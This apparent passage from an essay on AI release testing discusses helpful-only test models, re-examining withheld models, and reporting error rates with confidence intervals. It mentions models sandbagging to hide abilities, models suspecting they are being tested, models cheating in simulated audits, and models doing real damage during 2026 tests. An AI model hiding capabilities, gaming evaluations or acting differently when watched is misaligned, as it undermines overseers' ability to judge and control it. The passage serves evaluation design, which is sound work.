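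A version without safeguards may not exist, because developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time. They then have to make a "helpful-only" version for the test. This version is a slightly different model, and it would be dangerous if somebody stole it. Bowen and colleagues think strict access controls can manage this risk. The extra risk seems modest, since the developer already holds the main model's weights.

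### Checking withheld models without releasing them

A developer can choose withheld models at random for a more thorough examination, as medical researchers do with people who test negative. If it withholds only three or four models a year, it should examine all of them. A lender can approve a few refused applicants at random, but a developer can't responsibly release a suspect model to see what happens.

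The examination has to improve on the original tests, for example with more time, larger budgets, human experts and access to the model's internal activity. Training can help when the developer suspects that a model is hiding an ability. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct worked example restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was better for finding out what a model could do than for proving that the model had been hiding it.

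Simulated use can replace some of the missing experience. AISI has built a tool that imitates a coding agent's work inside an AI company, and models run in it suspect much less often that they are being tested. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor instructions, tools and code from actual use. Their score for how well the simulated conversations pass for real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models cheated about as often as they had in the less realistic tests, which is mildly reassuring about those tests, but the new conversations were still far from perfect imitations.

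Checks on withheld models need strong containment, because several models did real damage during tests in 2026. The examiners also shouldn't know which models the developer withheld, or they may look harder for faults in those. The developer can hide this by mixing in some models it approved.

Even a thorough examination can miss flaws, so some withheld models that pass it may have been unacceptable. If the examination never fails an acceptable model, the number of withheld models that pass is an upper limit on the number that were acceptable.

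### Reporting the results

Pollanen and *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* already report both kinds of error, though not for frontier models. A frontier developer could do the same, keeping evidence from planted flaws separate from evidence from real candidates.

Suppose the developer in the example has also decided whether to release 14 real candidates. It released 10, of which 9 have proved sound so far. It withheld 4, and a thorough examination found 3 unacceptable and 1 acceptable.

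| Measure | Result | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate among releases | 9 of 10 (90%) | 56% to 99.7% |
| False approval rate, planted flaws | 2 of 30 (6.7%) | 0.8% to 22% |
| False approval rate, real candidates | 1 of 4 (25%) | 0.6% to 81% |
| Wrongful withholding rate, clean test models | 6 of 30 (20%) | 8% to 39% |
| Wrongful withholding rate, real candidates | 1 of 10 (10%) | 0.3% to 45% |

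The test models give narrower intervals than the real candidates, which are the ones people care about. The two sets of results are compatible here only because there are so few real candidates. The intervals for the real candidates also depend on the assumption that all 14 came from one unchanging source, which is doubtful when each generation of models differs from the last. If the developer changes its rule, it should start a new table and submit new test models.

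The few real decisions can still show whether the rule was worth having. If a wrongful withholding counts as 1 unit of harm and a false approval as 5, the rule's errors on the 14 candidates add up to 6 units. Releasing all 14 would have done 20 units of harm, and withholding all 14 would have done 10.

The examination of the 4 withheld models might have been wrong. If 3 of them were acceptable, the rule did 8 units of harm, and releasing everything would have done 10. Releasing everything would have been better only if all 4 were acceptable, in which case it would have done 5 units of harm and the rule did 9. To defend its rule against the charge that it should have released everything, the developer only needs to show that at least one of the 4 withheld models was unacceptable.
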